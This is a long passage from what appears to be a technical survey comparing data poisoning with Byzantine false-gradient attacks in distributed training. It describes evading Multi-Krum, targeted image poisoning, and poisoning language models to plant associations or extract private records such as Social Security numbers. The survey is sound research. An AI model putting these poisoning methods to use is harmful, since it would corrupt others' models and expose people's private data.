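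The 2024 result compares the most harm that each attacker can do when the server uses the best available defence. Unlike the 2022 theorem, it doesn't convert gradient attacks into datasets, so there may be models that a gradient attacker can reach and a poisoner can't. But it drops several of the 2022 conditions: the loss needn't be convex, false gradients needn't converge, and the poisoner doesn't need an unlimited supply of examples.

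The result is also compatible with experiments, such as those of Fang and colleagues, in which false gradients did far more damage than poisoned data. The worst case is a maximum over training problems as well as attacks, and poisoning is this harmful on an artificial problem where a few honest workers may have very unusual data. On an ordinary image dataset, poisoning may do much less damage than false gradients.

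The result also doesn't show that the two attacks are equally harmful against every defence. Krum's κ stays above 6 however few workers are corrupt, so its guarantee against false gradients is much weaker than the trimmed mean's. The poisoning bound is consistent with poisoners harming Krum much less than gradient attackers do. The lower bounds of Shi and colleagues and of Ruan and colleagues grow with κ, but they assume the worst rule with a given κ, and Krum may not behave like that rule.

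The comparison concerns attackers who want to raise the overall training loss. Farhadkhani and colleagues leave targeted attacks, such as backdoors, to future work. Their lower bound also assumes that poisoners can choose their data freely, which an attacker who can change only labels can't do. Boudou and colleagues accept that the two threats have similar optimisation guarantees, but prove that false gradients can harm performance on unseen data more than poisoning can.

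## Which malicious gradients real data can produce in neural networks

Neither equivalence result shows whether a poisoner can copy a particular gradient attack on a neural network. The 2024 bounds compare only worst-case errors, and the 2022 proof doesn't apply to neural networks because their losses aren't convex and honest data don't determine one preferred set of parameters.

When contributors train one shared network in the ordinary way, no regulariser sits between the data and the model, so the gradient of each poisoned example goes straight into the average. What an attacker can do therefore depends on the range of the gradient, which is the set of vectors that permitted examples can produce, alone or averaged, at the network's current parameters.

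### Three nested sets of vectors

Bouaziz and colleagues distinguish three sets, each of which contains the next:

- All lists of d numbers, where d is the number of parameters. A gradient attacker can send any of them.
- The gradients of the loss on any input at all, including "images" whose pixel values no image file could store.
- The gradients of the loss on feasible inputs, such as images with pixel values from 0 to 255 and a valid label.

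A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, for a total of 3,072 values. The main network in the experiments has 1.6 million parameters, about 520 per image value. Varying one image while keeping its label fixed produces gradients that lie on a surface of at most 3,072 dimensions in a space of 1.6 million, so nearly all vectors are out of reach. Averaging gradients over several images gives the poisoner more freedom, but it takes about 520 images to have as many adjustable values as parameters, and even then some vectors may remain impossible.

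Some limits hold no matter how many images the poisoner adds. Lu and colleagues extend the limit behind their minimum dose for logistic regression to the last layer of any network trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Let W be the last layer's weights. By their formula, with ten classes, the dot product of W with its gradient is at least about −1.1 for any input and label, so averaging over many examples can't take it lower. A gradient attacker can report −1,000 × W and push these weights outwards as far as it likes.

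A poisoner may not need the missing vectors, though. Take a network with two parameters that multiplies its input x by a and then by b, with the loss ½(abx − y)² for the correct answer y. The gradient is

(abx − y) × x × (b, a)

The data affect only the factor in front. At a = 1 and b = 2, every possible example gives a gradient that is a multiple of (2, 1), so no dataset gives (1, 0). If the steps are small, training on any data also keeps a² − b² close to its starting value of −3. A poisoner therefore can't move the network to a = b = 3, as a gradient attacker can. But the poisoner can do the same damage by moving the network to about a = 2.76 and b = 3.26, where the product is also 9 and the network gives the same answers.

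### Turning false gradients into images

Earlier comparisons, such as the one by Fang and colleagues, let the gradient attacker respond in every round while the poison stayed fixed. Bouaziz and colleagues removed this difference by letting both attackers act at every step. Their poisoner sees the network's current weights, knows how the system combines gradients and updates the model, and adds newly made images to each batch. It doesn't see the honest images in the batch, but estimates their gradients from a separate sample of similar data. In an earlier version of the paper, Bouaziz and colleagues reported that once this sample was large enough, its exact size made little difference.

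An ordinary poisoner acts once, before training, and has none of this access. Bouaziz and colleagues call their setting impractical for now. A participant in federated learning could change its data in every round, but it would have little reason to do so if it could send false gradients instead.

They started from three gradient attacks:

- Gradient ascent reverses the average gradient, so that training raises the loss.
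- Orthogonal gradient turns the average at right angles to the honest gradient, so that training stalls.
- Little Is Enough, an attack from 2019, shifts each coordinate of the honest average by a multiple of that coordinate's spread among honest gradients.

Researchers convert a malicious gradient into data by comparing it with the gradient of a candidate image, adjusting the pixels to reduce the mismatch, and bringing any invalid pixel back into the permitted range. The idea comes from privacy research, in which an attacker reconstructs a private training image from its gradient. A matching image must exist in that case because a real image produced the gradient, but there may be none for a made-up gradient, so the search may find only an image whose gradient roughly matches.

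Bouaziz and colleagues used a toy problem to test how much damage one poisoned training step can do. They trained a small network on 1,000 points in a square, where a point's class depends on whether exactly one of its two coordinates exceeds 0.5. They then added a single mislabelled point, repeated until it made up a chosen share of the data, and took one more training step. At a share of 10%, the most harmful point brought accuracy close to guessing, but at 0.5%, one step wasn't enough to do this.

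### What the images did to a network

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with four runs per setting and between 1% and 48% poison in each batch. Each example counted as a separate worker. With plain averaging, even 1% contamination by any of the three false-gradient attacks kept the network's best validation accuracy at about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. This happened with both ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, an update rule that scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Without an attack, the network reached 67% under Adam.

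Poisoned images did less damage. At 1% poison under SGD, the data versions of gradient ascent and orthogonal gradient slowed training slightly at most. The data version of Little Is Enough made three of the four runs diverge, although every image had valid pixel values. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first data-poisoning attack to reduce a neural network to guessing with a minority of poisoned examples. They cite one earlier availability attack, which needed at least 80% poison and did less damage.

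Three failures out of four is a small sample, compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Early stopping, which keeps the version of the network with the best validation accuracy instead of the last one, limited the damage.

The size of the gradients probably explains why Little Is Enough worked where the other two attacks didn't. The attacker chooses the shift that changes the combined gradient most, and under plain averaging a larger shift always changes it more. The search therefore favours images with very large gradients, which can disrupt SGD. For the other two attacks, the search depends only on the direction of the average.

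The results under Adam fit this explanation, because Adam's scaling stops a huge gradient from causing a huge step. The data version of Little Is Enough didn't make the network collapse under Adam, but all three attacks delayed training. The table shows the network's best validation accuracy and the epoch (a full pass through the training data) at which the network reached it.

| Poison in each batch | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal gradient | Little Is Enough |
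|---|---|---|---|
| None | Epoch 4, 67.1% | Epoch 4, 67.1% | Epoch 4, 67.1% |
| 1% | Epoch 5, 66.4% | Epoch 5, 66.4% | Epoch 6, 66.3% |
| 5% | Epoch 7, 66.5% | Epoch 7, 65.3% | Epoch 7, 66.3% |
| 10% | Epoch 19, 63.6% | Epoch 14, 63.9% | Epoch 10, 65.7% |
| 20% | Epoch 34, 61.2% | Epoch 17, 62.5% | Epoch 22, 62.1% |

At 20% poison, gradient ascent lowered the network's accuracy by six percentage points, and the network took more than eight times as long to reach its best accuracy. For a large model, the extra computation alone could be expensive. But false gradients at the same levels kept accuracy at 10% under Adam too, which suggests that the images reproduced the size of a malicious gradient better than its direction.

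But Adam isn't a dependable defence. Bouaziz and colleagues also attacked small vision transformers trained with Adam. These networks, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, were harder to poison overall. With enough contamination, though, the data versions of gradient ascent and orthogonal gradient made them collapse, while Little Is Enough only slowed their training. Which attack converts best into data therefore depends on the network and the update rule.

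### Getting past Multi-Krum

Bouaziz and colleagues also tested SGD with Multi-Krum, which averages only the gradients that lie closest to their neighbours. For a version set to tolerate 10% corruption, the table shows the network's best accuracy when the attacker sent false gradients, and the share of poisoned images that Multi-Krum kept when the attacker had to poison data instead.

| Contamination | Gradient ascent: accuracy under false gradients | Gradient ascent: poisoned images kept | Little Is Enough: accuracy under false gradients | Little Is Enough: poisoned images kept |
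|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 0% | 42% | 92% |
| 5% | 63% | 0.02% | 15% | 91% |
| 10% | 34% | 0.2% | 10% | 97% |
| 20% | 10% | 91% | 10% | 87% |

Multi-Krum rejected nearly all the images that imitated gradient ascent until contamination exceeded the rule's limit. It kept most of the images that imitated Little Is Enough, because that attack's gradients stay within the ordinary variation among honest gradients. These images drastically reduced the network's accuracy at 5% contamination, half of what Multi-Krum should tolerate.

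But images that pass the filter don't always do much harm, because their gradients have to resemble honest ones, which limits how far they can push the model. Bouaziz and colleagues found that Multi-Krum made training more robust overall, though it slightly reduced accuracy. Multi-Krum was designed to defend against false gradients, but it also gave some protection against poisoned data. An attack designed to evade it still worked after being converted into images.

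### Tighter rules on what counts as an image

The main experiments required valid pixel values, but an image with valid pixels may not resemble a real photograph. Bouaziz and colleagues compared three feasible sets, using the Little Is Enough attack against SGD with plain averaging. The loosest set allowed any real numbers as pixels, the next required values from 0 to 255, and the strictest also required each poisoned image to be very close to a real one. The attack became weaker with each restriction.

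The strictest rule may be tighter than intended. As printed, it limits the total change, summed over all 3,072 values, to 32 brightness steps out of 255, which would leave a photograph almost unchanged. Other work on poisoning usually limits the change to each value separately, which lets an attacker change the image far more.

These experiments show that valid images can sometimes do as much damage as false gradients. A failed search doesn't prove that no suitable image exists, so the experiments can't establish the limits of the damage valid images can do. Bouaziz and colleagues say that heavy computation kept them from testing larger networks and datasets, and that better search methods might succeed more often.

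### Poison fixed before training

With a convex loss that has a single minimum, the finished model depends only on the final dataset. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) uses this to build a poisoned dataset one point at a time. The attack trains a model on the data so far, finds the point where this model's loss most exceeds the target model's, adds that point and repeats. After T added points, the largest remaining difference in loss is at most of order log(T)/T, provided some dataset could produce the target model.

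They also derived a minimum number of poisoned points needed to produce a given model. In one experiment, they tried to make a linear income classifier label a whole low-income group as high earners. Their attack added 1,866 points to 15,682 honest ones, and they proved that no attack could have produced the resulting model with fewer than about 1,667. The proof that their attack converges needs a convex loss, and they tried the method on neural networks only out of curiosity.

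A network's final parameters depend on the path that training takes, so poisoned data fixed before training has to work at parameters the attacker didn't foresee. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, showed that this is possible when the goal is narrow. Their attacker wants a network to misclassify one particular picture, for example a picture of an otter as a dog. Training on that picture with the label "dog" would achieve this, but a person checking the data would notice. The attacker instead slightly alters correctly labelled pictures of dogs, so that their gradients resemble the one the mislabelled otter would produce.

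Geiping and colleagues match only the direction of the gradients, and only at the parameters of one network already trained on clean data. Matching the gradients throughout training would be ideal, but they call it infeasible because the gradients' length changes so much. They prove that if the steps are small enough, each one reduces the attacker's loss as long as the training gradient and the attacker's gradient are less than 90 degrees apart. This condition is a single inequality, whereas copying a false gradient exactly in the 1.6-million-parameter network would mean satisfying 1.6 million equations.

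Nothing guarantees that the angle stays below 90 degrees throughout training. But Geiping and colleagues measured the average alignment and found that it remained positive with the poison and was negative without it.

The attack often worked on networks trained from new random starting points. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and each pixel value changed by at most 16 steps out of 255, it succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18, a standard image network. In a separate benchmark that limited changes to 8 steps, it succeeded 45% of the time, but only 8% when the victim used a different kind of network, VGG11. Designing the poison against three kinds of network raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against ResNet-18 with 0.05% of the images poisoned.

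Lowering a network's accuracy on all inputs is harder. Lu and colleagues damaged networks by overwriting their parameters, then looked for a fixed dataset that would make retraining produce the damaged parameters. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points and the amount of poison as a share of the clean data.

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Overwritten parameters | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison |
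|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 24.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

This did much more damage than earlier fixed poisons. Gradient matching, when adapted to reduce overall accuracy, lowered it by only 6.0 points on the CIFAR-10 network with 3% poison. Even so, one poisoned image for every clean one left that network about 77% accurate, far above random guessing.

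The chosen targets partly explain this. The overwritten CIFAR-10 network had lost only 21.7 points, so a perfect copy would have lost no more. Lu and colleagues could have aimed for a worse network, but stronger overwriting raised the amount of poison their formula required. Restricting poisoned MNIST images to the range of the clean ones reduced the loss at 10% poison from 20.1 points to 12.5, much as tighter feasible sets weakened the per-step attack.

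Lu and colleagues' theory also guarantees less for networks than for logistic regression. For training to reach the target parameters, the poison must cancel the clean gradient there. In a network, this doesn't ensure that training reaches the target, because the gradients can cancel at many points and training may end at another one.

### From images to text

The search is harder for text because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only replace a token (a word or piece of a word) whole. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by optimising over blends of tokens and then drawing real tokens from the result.

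Their purpose was to let the owner of a dataset detect that someone had trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, then adds text whose gradient resembles that of the secret pair, without including the pair itself. The researchers prepared this text with one model and then trained other models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. For a 360-million-parameter model, the added text made up 0.003% of the training data, or about 150,000 tokens out of 5 billion. The model then favoured the secret responses so clearly that the odds of a coincidence were about 1 in 10¹⁴. Performance on standard benchmarks didn't change significantly.

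So fixed text can plant a chosen association in a language model that the poisoner doesn't control. But the effect was subtle. The test counted a success whenever a token of the response was among the model's 20 most likely predictions, which is much easier to achieve than making the model write that token. The owner also had to know the model's architecture and how it divides text into tokens.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to make a model memorise and reveal a private record that the attacker has never seen, such as someone's Social Security number. The direct attack alters the training procedure to raise the loss on wrong numbers, which makes the real one stand out. The data poisoning attack leaves the procedure alone and adds examples whose ordinary gradients push the model in roughly the same direction. The attacker prepares these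 examples in advance on a substitute model with the same architecture.

Direct interference extracted up to 100% of the secrets from language models, and poisoned data extracted up to 86%. For models that handle both images and text, the figures were 90% and 83%. The data version matches only the direction of the direct attack's gradient, and only on the substitute model, so Al Mamun and colleagues go too far in calling it "structurally equivalent" to the direct attack. Still, the close success rates show that, for a specific goal, fixed data can achieve most of what control over training can.

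Poisoners who rely on web text face a further restriction, because developers filter what they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces HALFLIFE, a method for measuring whether text that an attacker adds to webpages survives crawling, extraction and filtering. Text optimised for its gradient needn't read like normal prose, so a quality filter might remove it. Both language-model experiments above bypassed filtering by putting their poison straight into the training data.

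## Why Byzantine workers do more harm on unseen data

People who use a trained model care about its loss on new examples. Boudou and colleagues divide the avoidable part of this loss into the optimisation error and the generalisation error. The generalisation error is the difference between the loss on the honest workers' training data and the loss on new examples from the same workers. They prove that when at least a third of the workers are corrupt and the server uses a particular robust aggregation rule, false gradients can cause a larger generalisation error than any poisoned datasets can. The proven ratio between these two generalisation errors grows without limit only as the corrupt share approaches one half.

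### How much one example can matter

The proof uses uniform stability. Suppose each honest worker holds m examples, and we replace one example and repeat the training. The algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if the expected losses of the two resulting models differ by at most ε on every example, whichever honest example we replace.

A stable algorithm can't have a large generalisation error. A training example and a new example from the same worker come from the same distribution, so they differ systematically only in that the model has trained on one of them. Swapping the two changes one example in the training data, which changes the loss by at most ε, so the losses on training data and new data differ by at most ε on average.

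Without attackers, gradient descent is stable if the loss is convex and smooth, no example's gradient is longer than C, and the learning rate γ is small enough. Suppose two training runs use data that differ in one example. With n workers holding m examples each, replacing that example changes the average gradient by at most 2C/(nm). A gradient step on the data that both runs share can't increase the distance between the two models, so that distance grows by at most 2γC/(nm) per round. The loss changes by at most C per unit of distance, so after T rounds the two losses differ by at most 2γC²T/(nm), which shrinks towards zero as the workers collect more data.

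Corrupted workers add to this instability. Only the honest data change between the two runs, so poisoners submit the same datasets both times. In Boudou and colleagues' model, poisoners know the distributions that honest examples come from, but not which examples the honest workers drew. Byzantine workers in that model see every honest report.

The server uses smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). It measures the variance of every possible group of n − f reports in the direction where that group is most spread out, then averages the group with the smallest result. When the reports are single numbers, SMEA averages the n − f numbers with the smallest variance. Its optimisation error is of the best possible order, but checking every group soon becomes impractical. With ten corrupted workers out of 100, there are about 17 trillion groups.

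For convex losses, the extra instability is γC²T times a factor of the following order:

| Share of workers corrupted | False gradients | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a third | Between f/(n − 2f) and √(f/(n − f)) | f/(n − f) |
| A third or more, but not close to half | √(f/(n − f)) | f/(n − f) |
| Close to half | At least √(f/(n − 2f)) | f/(n − f) |

The formulas in the middle row are the same up to a constant. For shares between a third and a half, f/(n − f) lies between 0.5 and 1, and its square root lies between 0.71 and 1. The gap between the two attacks becomes large when the corrupted share is close to half. With 50 corrupted workers out of 101, the factor is about 7 for false gradients and just under 1 for poisoned data.

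### Why poisoners can add only so much instability

Boudou and colleagues illustrate both attacks with the loss zθ, where the model is a single number θ and each example is a number z between −C and C. The gradient is z for every θ.

Suppose C = 1 and three workers hold 100 examples each. One worker is a poisoner, so SMEA averages the two reports that are closest together. Worker 1 holds only zeros, worker 2 only copies of −1, and worker 3 only copies of 0.995. Either worker 2 or worker 3 could be the poisoner. The closest reports are 0 and 0.995, so the server averages them to 0.4975 and moves the model in the negative direction.

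If the poisoner changes one of worker 1's zeros to −1, worker 1 reports −0.01, which is 0.99 away from worker 2's report and 1.005 away from worker 3's. The server therefore pairs worker 1 with worker 2, gets an average of −0.505, and moves the model in the positive direction. If the learning rate times the number of rounds equals 1, the model ends at −0.4975 in the original run and 0.505 in the poisoned run. The poisoner reversed the result by changing one of worker 1's hundred examples, and did nothing during training.

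Poisoned data can't do much more harm than this. The groups that SMEA averages in the two runs always share at least n − 2f workers. Gradient steps on the shared workers' data can't push the models apart, even if some of those workers are poisoners, because a poisoned gradient is still the gradient of a convex, smooth loss. At most f members of the group differ between the runs, and replacing one report with another changes the sum by at most 2C, so these replacements add at most 2γC × f/(n − f) to the distance between the models in each round. For the three workers, the full bound on the difference in loss is 1.01, and the difference in the example is 1.0025.

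The instability here comes from the server switching abruptly from one group to another. Plain averaging involves no such switch, so poisoners would add no instability, but the optimisation error could be unlimited. Boudou and colleagues leave open whether any robust rule can avoid this instability.

### How Byzantine workers exploit a single example

Byzantine workers can send vectors longer than any real gradient, and they can behave differently in the two runs. Suppose the loss is the same and there are 15 workers, five of them corrupt. Five honest workers hold only copies of 1 and the other five hold only copies of −1, with 100 examples each. The corrupt workers all send 2. The ten reports with the smallest variance are now the five 2s and the five 1s. Their variance is 0.25, compared with 1 for the ten honest reports. SMEA averages the 2s and 1s to 1.5 and discards half of the honest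 workers.

The corrupted workers also watch one of the honest workers that normally report 1. If one of its examples changes to 0, its report falls to 0.99. The corrupted workers then switch to an enormous number, so the server discards them and averages the honest reports, which almost cancel out. Changing one honest example in a thousand therefore determines whether the model moves far from 0 or stays near it.

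Boudou and colleagues use this switch in their proof. Sending −2 instead of the enormous number would do more harm, because the server would then favour the workers reporting −1. The table compares several versions, again with the learning rate times the number of rounds equal to 1.

| What the corrupted workers send | Final model, original data | Final model, one example changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
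| Always 2 | −1.5 | −1.499 | 0.001 |
| 1, or −1 after the change | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, or an enormous number after the change | −1.5 | 0.001 | 1.501 |
| 2, or −2 after the change | −1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

No poisoned datasets could produce a difference above 1.002 here. Switching between values that real data could produce roughly doubles that difference, and oversized reports add nothing without the switch. Combining the two does the most harm, because the corrupted workers can raise their reports to just under 3 before SMEA drops them, which brings the difference close to 4.

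The threshold of one third comes from the size of the group that the server averages. Once a third of the workers are corrupt, they can fill the group with honest workers from only one camp. With fewer corrupt workers, the group has to include honest workers from both camps, and the false reports must stay closer to the honest ones to keep the variance down. When honest workers are evenly split between 1 and −1, the largest report that SMEA would keep is 1.15 with one corrupt worker out of 15, 1.67 with three, 3 with five and 4.02 with seven. A poisoner can always report 1, so a lone Byzantine worker gains little from being able to report larger values.

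The attack also works when honest workers compute each gradient on one random example. The corrupted workers must then wait until the worker they are watching draws the changed example, and remember having seen it. This takes at least on the order of m rounds.

### From instability to errors on new examples

Uniform stability gives only an upper limit on the generalisation error, so an unstable algorithm might still do well on new data. Boudou and colleagues therefore construct a case in which the generalisation error is proportional to the uniform stability. Each honest worker has one example. All but one of these workers always draw the same value, and the other draws 0 or −C with equal probability.

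If that worker draws −C, the model's loss on the training example is −Cθ, but its expected loss on a new example is −Cθ/2. If the worker draws 0, the training loss is 0 and the expected loss on a new example is still −Cθ/2. Averaging over both cases, and over the n − f honest workers, gives a generalisation error equal to the instability divided by 4(n − f). With five corrupted workers out of 15, the error is a fortieth of the instability. The attack does harm by making the model depend on a random draw that is unrelated to future examples.

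Theorem 4.2 uses this construction to compare the two threats. When at least a third of the workers are corrupt, there is a Byzantine attack whose generalisation error exceeds that of every poisoning attack by a factor of order

(n − f)/√(f(n − 2f))

For 15 workers, this is 2 when five are corrupt and about 3 when seven are. For 100 workers, it is 2.1 when 40 are corrupt and 5.2 when 49 are. The formula omits constants, so it gives how fast the gap grows, not the actual ratio of the errors in these cases.

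Boudou and colleagues also simulated the construction with 15 workers, five rounds and between one and seven corrupted workers. Under data poisoning, the measured error closely matched the theoretical maximum, which is 0.03 with one corrupted worker, 0.15 with five and 0.31 with seven. A Byzantine attack designed for this problem did much more harm for every number of corrupted workers, including when they made up less than a third of the total. In this attack, the corrupted workers sent the most extreme reports that SMEA would still accept, in a direction that depended on the coin toss. For each number of corrupted workers, the researchers also chose which workers were corrupt so that the honest reports would vary as much as possible. The simulation therefore tests the theory on its own artificial worst case, and doesn't measure how often such a gap would arise in practice.

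### Why the optimisation bounds show no such gap

In the example with 15 workers, the original honest data average zero, so the training loss is zero for every θ. An attack that moves the model to −1.5 therefore causes no optimisation error. The movement is harmful only because it depends heavily on one example.

An optimisation bound limits how far the server's output can be from the honest average in each round, whatever the source of the corrupted reports. A stability proof compares two runs, so it can use the fact that poisoned datasets are the same in both runs and that their gradients obey the same limits as honest ones.

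The two analyses also make different assumptions about those limits. Farhadkhani and colleagues' optimisation lower bound assumes that the variance of honest gradients is at most ζ², but doesn't limit the length of any one gradient. In that proof, with seven of 15 workers corrupted, a poisoner can report a gradient about three times as long as ζ. Boudou and colleagues cap the length of every example's gradient at C, and the honest standard deviation in their Byzantine construction is also C, so only Byzantine workers can go beyond the honest spread. Part of the gap therefore comes from a cap that binds only poisoners, and that part might not appear under the 2024 assumptions.

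In their 2024 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues found that the two threats lead to comparable loss on unseen data in the long run. This is compatible with the later result because the 2024 analysis mainly uses a streaming setting, where honest workers draw new examples from their distributions in every round. With no fixed training set to overfit, training minimises the expected loss on new examples, so an optimisation bound applies directly to unseen data. Boudou and colleagues' workers draw their examples before training and reuse them, so the training loss can differ from the loss on new data. Training that passes only once through a very large dataset is closer to the streaming setting.

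The 2022 theorem is also compatible with the gap. In the theorem, the poisoned data is chosen to match a gradient attack on a given set of the other users' datasets. In each run of the 15-worker example, the corrupted workers send the same number in every round, so their attack satisfies the theorem's convergence condition. But one poisoned dataset can't match what they do in both runs.

Letting poisoners see the honest examples before choosing their own data would close only part of the gap. They could then submit different datasets in the two runs, but their gradients would still have norm at most C. This would at most double the instability they can add, by the same argument as before.

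### How far the result extends

The gap keeps growing only if the loss lets the model drift indefinitely, as zθ does. Strongly convex losses prevent this. If the curvature is at least μ and no gradient is longer than C, any two permitted models are at most 2C/μ apart, so their losses differ by at most 2C²/μ under any attack. Boudou and colleagues also prove that poisoners who control at least a third of the workers can force instability of order C²/μ, given enough rounds. For strongly convex losses, then, false gradients can be more destabilising than poisoned data by at most a constant factor, even when nearly half of the workers are corrupt.

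When less than a third of workers are corrupted, nobody has proved that the gap is larger than a constant factor for any convex loss. For one corrupted worker in 100, the upper bound on extra instability is about ten times as high for false gradients as for poisoned data. However, Boudou and colleagues conjecture in an appendix that the bound for false gradients is too high, and that the true order is f/(n − 2f), which at this share is almost the same as the poisoning bound. Shares below a third matter most in practice if Shejwalkar and colleagues' low estimates of the corrupted share are right.

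The gap also depends on how much honest workers' gradients differ. In another appendix, Boudou and colleagues replace one factor of C in the Byzantine bound with a measure of this variation. If every worker draws data from the same distribution and uses all of it in each round, their gradients become more alike as m grows, and the extra instability from either attack shrinks. They think this refinement adds little insight, because in the worst case the variation is as large as C. But it does show that the attack depends on the opposing camps in their construction.

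The results for neural networks are only upper bounds on instability. They apply to non-convex losses under stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate that falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round. The bound for poisoning is again lower than the bound for false gradients, but the ratio between them is raised to the power 1/(1 + c), where c depends on the learning rate. With c = 1, a ratio of four becomes two. Comparing these bounds doesn't prove that false gradients cause more instability, since the true instability under false gradients could be well below its bound.

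The upper bounds for convex losses extend beyond SMEA. The Byzantine bound holds for any rule that meets the robustness definition, with variance measured in the direction where it is largest. The poisoning bound holds for any rule that averages n − f of the reports, including Multi-Krum when it keeps that many. But the attacks used to prove the lower bounds are tailored to SMEA, and Boudou and colleagues leave open whether the trimmed mean has a comparable gap. They expect similar results for training with momentum but haven't fully worked them out.

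Capping the length of reports would prevent the unlimited growth. An honest report is never longer than C, so a server that knew C could shorten any longer report without affecting honest workers. The average would have length at most C, so the two runs could separate by at most 2γC per round. In the 15-worker example, this would limit the difference to 2 instead of 4. A real server would have to estimate C, and a cap set too low would distort honest reports. Boudou and colleagues recommend studying such caps, as well as cryptographic proofs that a worker computed its report from data fixed in advance.

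### What experiments can confirm

In earlier experiments, models did worse on new examples under Byzantine attacks than under data poisoning, although theory predicted similar damage. Boudou and colleagues present their theorem as the solution to this paradox. It may be part of the explanation, but those experiments mostly reported test accuracy. Test accuracy also falls when an attack stops the model from fitting the training data, so it can't show how much of the damage is generalisation error. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, which Boudou and colleagues cite, only 20 of the 100 workers were corrupt. At that share, the proven gap is at most a constant factor, and weak poisoning attacks remain a plausible reason for much of the difference.

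A follow-up from the same group, *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026), measures generalisation error on more realistic problems. In this study, honest workers add random noise to their reports to protect their privacy. The noise helps corrupted workers by spreading out the honest reports, so SMEA accepts false reports that are further from the truth. But it also hinders them by making it harder to detect whether a particular example is in the data, and their switch depends on detecting it.

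In the attack behind the theory, the corrupted workers already know every honest example except one. They send harmless vectors while they collect honest reports, then run a statistical test for the missing example and choose their false reports according to the result. When there is little noise, the test works often enough for the attack to succeed, and adding noise makes training less stable. Once there is so much noise that the test is hardly better than guessing, the instability falls towards zero. Boudou and colleagues say that practical privacy settings are usually in the range where more noise does more harm.

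The experiments used seven workers, with 200 examples on each honest worker. They trained logistic regression on synthetic data and on MNIST, and a small neural network on CIFAR-10. As the noise increased, the generalisation error first rose and then fell, though the results for the neural network were harder to interpret. On the synthetic data, the error was markedly higher with three corrupted workers than with one or two. This fits the theory's threshold of a third of the workers, since two out of seven is below a third and three out of seven is above it.

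These experiments support the predicted effects of noise and of the corrupted share, but they don't test the switch itself, because the corrupted workers used an existing attack that searches in each round for the most damaging report SMEA will accept. The main experiments also don't include poisoners for comparison, and the size of the gap between the two threats on ordinary data remains unmeasured.

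## Why plain averaging can win when only labels are corrupted

Robust aggregation discards or shrinks unusual reports, some of which come from honest workers. If the attack is weak enough, this does more harm than the attack. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) studied poisoners who mislabel their examples but otherwise follow the training procedure, such as hostile users who mark spam as "not spam". They proved that when honest workers' data differ greatly, the plain average's error is of the best possible order. The paper extends a conference version by Peng, Li and Ling (2024), which assumed exact gradients.

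### How far a wrong label can move a gradient

Softmax regression extends logistic regression to K classes. It has a separate list of weights for each class and turns the K scores into probabilities p₁ to p_K. For an example with input x, the gradient for the weights of class k is

(p_k − 1) × x if k is the label, and p_k × x otherwise

The label determines only which class gets the −1. Changing the label from 3 to 8 adds x to the gradient for class 3 and subtracts x from the gradient for class 8. This change has length √2 × ‖x‖ whatever the model's weights, so wrong labels can move a worker's average gradient by at most √2 times the average length of its inputs.

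Peng and colleagues define A as the largest distance, over all θ, between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest average. For inputs without negative entries, such as pixel values, they prove that A is at most 2√K times the length of the longest average input of any worker. They don't prove a bound for neural networks, but they measured A while training two small ones and found that it stayed bounded.

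The limit depends on labels coming from a fixed list. In linear regression the label is a number and the gradient grows in proportion to the error, so an attacker who can submit any number as a label can move the average as far as they like without changing the inputs.

### The error under each rule

Let δ = f/n be the share of poisoned workers. If the honest gradients average h and the poisoned ones average p, the server's mean is (1 − δ)h + δp. This differs from h by δ(p − h), which has length at most δA because p is within A of h. While h is longer than δA, a small enough step still lowers the honest loss, so training can stall only where the length of h is at most δA. The permanent error, measured as the squared length of h, is therefore of order δ²A².

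The error of a robust rule depends on two other quantities, the heterogeneity ξ and a coefficient ρ, which no longer stands for a global model. Heterogeneity is the largest distance at any θ between one honest worker's gradient and h. The coefficient limits the rule's output, whose distance from the honest average must never exceed ρ times the largest distance between an honest report and that average. The same reasoning gives a permanent error of order ρ²ξ².

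No rule can have a ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ) when fewer than a third of the workers are corrupt, or below 1 when a third or more are. Both limits exceed δ, so whenever A is no larger than ξ, the mean has a better guarantee than any robust rule can have under this definition. Peng and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that cannot distinguish honest workers from corrupt ones has a worst-case error of at least δ² × min(A², ξ²)/8. The proof again uses two situations in which the server receives the same reports. If A is of the same order as ξ or smaller, the mean matches this lower bound up to a constant factor.

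They show that this happens in softmax regression when each honest worker holds data from a single class that no other honest worker has, provided the poisoners' inputs are about as long as the honest workers'. "Same order" is loose here, because with nine honest workers and ten classes their formulas allow A to be almost eight times ξ, which would multiply the mean's error by about 60. But in their experiments, A and ξ were close.

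The table gives the remaining error as a multiple of ξ² when A = ξ. FABA, one of the rules compared, discards the report farthest from the current average, does this f times in total, and averages the rest. The last column restores the constants in ρ for nine honest workers and one poisoner.

| Rule | Order | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.1, with constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | δ² | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
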